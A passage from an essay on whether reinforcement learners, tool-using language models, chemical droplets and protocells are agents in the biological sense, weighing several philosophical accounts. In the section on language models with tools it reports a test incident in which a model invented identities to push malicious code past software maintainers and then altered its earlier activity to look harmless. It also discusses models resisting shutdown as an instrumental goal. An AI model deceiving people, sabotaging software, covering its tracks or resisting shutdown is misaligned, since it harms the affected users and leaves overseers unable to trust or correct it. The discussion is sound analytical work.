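where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that going left earns 1 point and ends the game, while going right earns nothing but leads to a room where the next move earns 10. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose all the estimates start at zero and the program corrects each by half the error. The first time the program goes right, its estimate for going right stays at zero, but its estimate for the move in the room rises to 5. The second time, the error for going right is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so that estimate rises to 2.25, which is more than going left can earn. With practice, the estimate approaches 9.

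If the programmer puts a minus sign in front of every reward, the same program learns to go left, and learns it just as well. The change does not affect how long the program keeps running. The main reason for calling a reward function an external norm is that nothing in the learner's own organisation favours one reward over its opposite. Reversing a bacterium's motors would also make it swim the other way, but it would still need sugar to survive.

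Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria come from the system itself. For supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled, they answer no to both. A control system such as a thermostat registers how far it is from its target at each moment, and a reinforcement learner can also register whether its earlier behaviour turned out well. Rafiee and Sutton think this captures an important part of normativity, but they conclude that the criteria remain external even in reinforcement learning, a field Sutton helped found.

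Some learners receive rewards for making progress, such as getting better at predicting what they will sense next. Such a learner sets itself new tasks as it masters old ones, so it depends less on goals fixed in advance. Rafiee and Sutton count this as a step towards autonomy but not full autonomy. A defender might object that evolution gave animals curiosity and hunger in much the same way, and hardly anybody calls those drives external. On the organisational account, hunger is the animal's own because it tracks something the animal's body needs to keep going. This explanation applies less well to curiosity, which often has no such link. The account would presumably have to treat curiosity like animals' other goals that are no longer tied to their needs.

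Butlin makes the strongest case that reinforcement learners have norms of their own. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to produce an output because an internal state indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin objects that AlexNet, which few people would call an agent, meets it too. AlexNet learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and after training, the internal pattern that goes with pandas makes it answer "panda".

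AlexNet's outputs do not affect which image it receives next, and it is trained on the correct answer for each one. DQN's moves do affect its later inputs, and its training takes this into account. Butlin therefore requires that a system learn to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a series of interactions with its environment. This excludes a program that follows a route its programmer worked out, because the program has learned nothing. It also excludes a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because playing one machine does not change the situation it faces next.

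The norm then comes from the learner's history, much as it does on the etiological account. DQN makes a move because similar moves led to higher scores. Butlin argues that a history of this kind gives the whole system a goal, and not just functions to its parts, because the whole system carries out the series of exchanges with the environment.

This makes a reward a better source of norms for the learner than a householder is for a thermostat. But it has the same drawbacks as the etiological account of function. Butlin counts DQN as an agent, but not a second program that learned from labelled examples to make exactly the same moves. He also accepts that a perfect copy of an adult human that appeared by chance would not immediately be an agent, so he would presumably say the same of the lion without ancestors. On his view, DQN remains an agent after its training stops, because that training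 still explains its moves, whereas Kenton and colleagues would say that the fixed program no longer adapts.

Butlin explicitly sets biological theories of agency aside rather than claiming to refute them. He suggests that it would count in favour of his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. In that case, a program that plays Atari games would be an agent and a bacterium probably would not, the reverse of what Christensen and Hooker wanted. Butlin looks for a standard that explains why the system behaves as it does, which a reward supplies, while the organisational account requires one that affects whether the system continues to exist.

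DQN, a reinforcement learner, does not make its reward its own the way the tailor does with fashion. It responds when it falls short, but it has no way of life that depends on its score. Its developers may delete a program that scores badly, but they would be enforcing their own standard, like the householder who smashes the thermostat.

### Language models with tools

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. When it writes, it adds its choice to the text and predicts again. Developers turn such models into "agents" by connecting them to web browsers and other programs, storing notes for later, and prompting them to plan and to check their own work.

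In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test large language models against the three conditions. On individuality, they point out that it is hard to say what the system is. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. None of these produces or maintains itself. The model also lacks a norm of its own, because answering badly does not put it at risk of running down, and its developers chose the measure of error used to train it. Its answers look purposeful because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and because further training kept it within limits that people approve of.

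Barandiaran and Almendros give a less clear-cut answer on interactional asymmetry. A language model without added tools or memory does nothing until somebody prompts it, and keeps no memory of a conversation apart from the text itself. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. But the model's output becomes part of its next input, so it can influence what it does later, and tools and memory increase this influence. They conclude that language models are automata, which carry out complex operations without supervision but do not set their own norms.

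Some of their evidence is now out of date. They doubted that the systems could do long tasks without a person to correct them, because small errors add up. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of success and one error ruins the result, a 50-step task succeeds 36 per cent of the time and a 200-step task less than 2 per cent. More recently, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more. This means the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, not that it can work alone for 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, a system that can do this must either make very few errors or notice and repair many of them.

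Developers now train models to reason in writing before they answer, and while reasoning a model can check a result and try something else. Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it therefore needs qualifying. The claim that these systems are essentially reactive also looks weaker for a model that runs programs, keeps files and decides what to look at next, because it changes its own coupling with a computer network about as clearly as a bacterium changes its heading.

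These systems may also be agents by Butlin's test. In 2022 he denied that models trained only to predict the next word were agents, because a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs during that training. But in reinforcement learning on whole chains of reasoning, each step becomes part of the input to the next, and the reward depends on how the chain turns out.

None of this affects individuality or the origin of the norm. Wong distinguishes architectural approaches to agency, which identify agents by a certain internal organisation, from behavioural ones, which identify them by whether their conduct makes sense only if one treats them as agents. METR's figure is behavioural evidence of how reliably a model reaches goals that someone gave it. If the model became able to do month-long tasks, it would pursue those goals more capably, but whether they were its own would be as open as before.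 *E. coli* has norms on the organisational account, although it couldn't do any of METR's tasks.

A harder case is a model that seems to adopt goals nobody gave it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) discusses an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from a cyber-security test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to get one of them to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programs explicitly but help a system reach the goals it has.

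Staying switched on could be an instrumental goal of this kind. A model might resist being shut down in order to finish its task, but the same reasoning would favour shutting down if that were the quickest way to finish. Its resistance would therefore only resemble concern for its own survival, which the organisational account treats as the source of norms. A bacterium does not stay alive for the sake of a task. The resemblance could still matter a great deal for safety, because a system that resists being switched off is dangerous whatever its reasons.

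### Droplets and protocells

Chemists can make a drop of oil travel through water by itself. In one version, an ingredient of the oil reacts with the water to form a soap-like substance. If more of it forms on one side of the drop than on the other, the difference in surface tension makes the liquid flow, which moves the drop. As the drop moves, it leaves used-up water behind and reaches fresh water, which keeps the reaction going.

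The motion thus helps maintain the reaction that causes it. Some drops also move along chemical gradients, which makes them look much like bacteria. But surface tension holds the drop together whether or not the reaction is running, and the drop cannot make more of its fuel. It also doesn't have one part that registers the gradient and another that responds. The gradient acts directly on the surface tension, so the drop is closer to a marble in a bowl than to *E. coli*.

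A protocell that made its own membrane from food would do much better. Barandiaran's version meets the conditions on boundary and norm, and would meet the third if its internal state controlled what crossed the membrane. Many laboratory protocells are just bags of fatty molecules that grow when an experimenter adds more of the molecules, so they don't make their own membrane material.

On the organisational account, a chemist who built the complete protocell would have made an artificial agent. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) take a stricter view in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*. They hold that only cells have minimal agency, and that organisms differ from flames and other self-organising systems partly because each organism comes from an earlier one. If agency required such an ancestry, neither the complete protocell nor the first living cell would be an agent, which makes the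 requirement hard to accept.

### Is the barrier one of principle?

If a protocell could qualify, being artificial is no obstacle in itself, but some theorists think that being a computer is. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that agency and cognition are not computational at all. They start from the problem of relevance, which is that an organism has to find out what matters in its situation before it can reason about it. For example, a porpoise and a single-celled paramecium both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, while the porpoise has to deal with currents and drag. What is relevant about the water therefore depends partly on the organism.

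Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and few problems come ready-made.
2. What is relevant to it depends on its goals, and it has goals of its own only because it has to keep producing itself to stay alive.
3. An algorithm, meaning a finite set of formal instructions, exists in a "small world" whose rules define every problem in advance. It therefore never faces the problem of relevance.
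4. An organism's goals, actions and opportunities continually shape one another, and no algorithm can completely capture this process.
5. So an organism's agency is not a computation, and no algorithm is an agent.

The second premise restates the organisational account and has the same gap between needing something to survive and having a norm. The third premise is the weakest. It is true by definition of an algorithm on paper, but a machine that runs an algorithm is a physical object in the same large world as an organism. A delivery robot meets dogs and puddles that nobody listed for it. Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an algorithm can solve only problems that its rules contain "explicitly or implicitly". But whenever a machine copes with something new, one can say afterwards that the solution was implicit in its rules. By that standard, a bacterium's response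 to a new poison is implicit in its chemistry. Defending the premise requires a way to tell what is implicit in a machine's rules before seeing whether the machine succeeds.

The fourth premise is also doubtful if it rests only on mutual dependence, because scientists routinely calculate with quantities that depend on one another, as in Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria. A better defence is that such models fix the list of relevant quantities at the start, while life keeps adding to it. Soto and Sonnenschein mention the swim bladder of fish, which gave bacteria a new place to live when it evolved. Nobody could have listed this possibility beforehand. But this example concerns evolution over a very long time, and it is not obvious that a bacterium swimming up a gradient does anything comparable.

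Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish simulating a process from carrying it out. A computer that simulates digestion gets no nourishment from it, and simulating bacteria does not make the computer need food. They add that the theory of computation began as a description of what people do when they calculate by fixed rules, so it is a mistake to assume that the brain or the world must be a computer. These points are a good reason not to infer agency from a successful simulation, but they do not show that a computer-controlled machine could never maintain itself.

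Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extends the argument to robots. Engineers design computers so that software is as independent of hardware as possible, whereas an organism's parts and the instructions for making them belong to one process. He concludes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, however indirectly people specify them, and that putting the algorithm into a robot does not change this. But engineers chose to separate software from hardware because it is useful. Jaeger predicts that if general intelligence is ever created, it will come from a biological laboratory, and he allows that radical changes in materials and computer design might make a difference. He gives reasons to think that present methods lead nowhere near agency in the biological sense, which is a weaker claim than that no artefact could have it.

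### Machines that have to keep themselves going

Froese and Ziemke draw a more practical conclusion from the same theory. They derive two design principles for enactive AI from two requirements, both of which they consider necessary. The system must have *constitutive autonomy*, meaning that it produces and maintains its own identity, and it must have *adaptivity* in Di Paolo's sense. They admit that meeting both requirements is a serious challenge for current methods.

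The challenge is partly that engineers normally decide what a machine is for and then build parts that do it. If the norm has to come from the machine's own organisation, they can only set up conditions in which a self-maintaining system might form, and cannot be sure that its norms will suit them. This is an advantage for Froese and Ziemke, who are mainly interested in such systems as models of living things. For a practical task such as cleaning floors, a company would probably prefer a machine designed for that purpose.

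It is also unclear what an artificial system should have to maintain. Rafiee and Sutton suggest battery charge, the state of the hardware and learned competence as candidates, without choosing among them. Battery charge is the easiest to maintain, but the vacuum cleaner shows that maintaining it proves little. Hardware would be more convincing, because a robot that made and replaced its own worn parts would have something like closure of constraints. Learned competence is the most interesting candidate for software. DQN lost its ability to play one game when its developers trained it on another, so its skills were precarious, but it did nothing to protect them. A learner that sought out practice because a skill was fading would come closer to meeting the second requirement than one that was only rewarded for points, though its hardware would still last without the skill.

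Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks machines of this kind could be dangerous long before they were intelligent. He argues that bacteria and invasive species such as zebra mussels do great harm with little or no intelligence, because they gather energy and reproduce. A simple robot that could obtain its own fuel and build its own replacements might do the same. He proposes engineering standards to restrict machines that take energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits of computer networks to detect any that have emerged unnoticed.

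The essay is speculative, and Hossaini is too quick to equate gathering energy with self-production. A solar-powered garden lamp gathers its own energy and is harmless. His proposal would be more useful if it applied to machines that use the energy to repair or copy themselves. But he is right that a system can have intelligence without agency in the biological sense, or agency without intelligence. Today's language models are highly capable but don't maintain themselves, while the machines that worry him would maintain themselves without being highly capable.

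### Looser definitions for other purposes

Many people who call AI systems agents do not care whether the systems resemble cells. Fourie lists several definitions that consider only what a system can do. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders describe agents by their interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, where autonomy is roughly the ability to act without outside direction. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel profile AI systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and the generality of their abilities. Such a profile can help a regulator decide how closely to supervise a system, whereas knowing whether the system has a metabolism could not.

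Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also want a definition that does not require life or consciousness, but they object to replacing the line between agents and non-agents with a scale. They argue that people treat the two differently, relying on machines but trusting agents. In their model, an agent's actions and the goals it forms always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, its range of possible responses and its surroundings. Its actions and goals also change all three. They concluded in 2024 that language models did not yet meet this standard, and suggested adding long-term memory and tools that act on the world. Developers have since done much of this, so that conclusion needs to be reassessed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also hold that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but are not individuals in the sense their model requires. Their view therefore implies that a future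 machine could be an agent while a bacterium is not.

None of these definitions is the one true definition, and the same goes for Okasha's four meanings of "agent" in biology. Fourie's account of the law shows why. It separates legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, from moral agency, which involves intentions and inner motives. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, though it is not alive and many of the people in it may not intend what it does. A newborn, by contrast, is a legal person who cannot yet sign a contract. Fourie regards legal agency for individual AI systems as controversial but worth considering when nobody can trace a system's conduct to a particular human decision.

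The looser definitions mislead only when someone draws a conclusion that depends on a stricter one. Calling a model an agent because it plans and uses tools does not show that anything can go well or badly for it. A model with no norms of its own may fail the stricter definition and still be harmful, or act in ways its developers cannot predict. A court deciding who pays for the damage after a model breaks into a company's network needs to know who deployed the model, what they told it to do and what they could have foreseen. It can establish these facts without deciding whether the model was acting on its own behalf.
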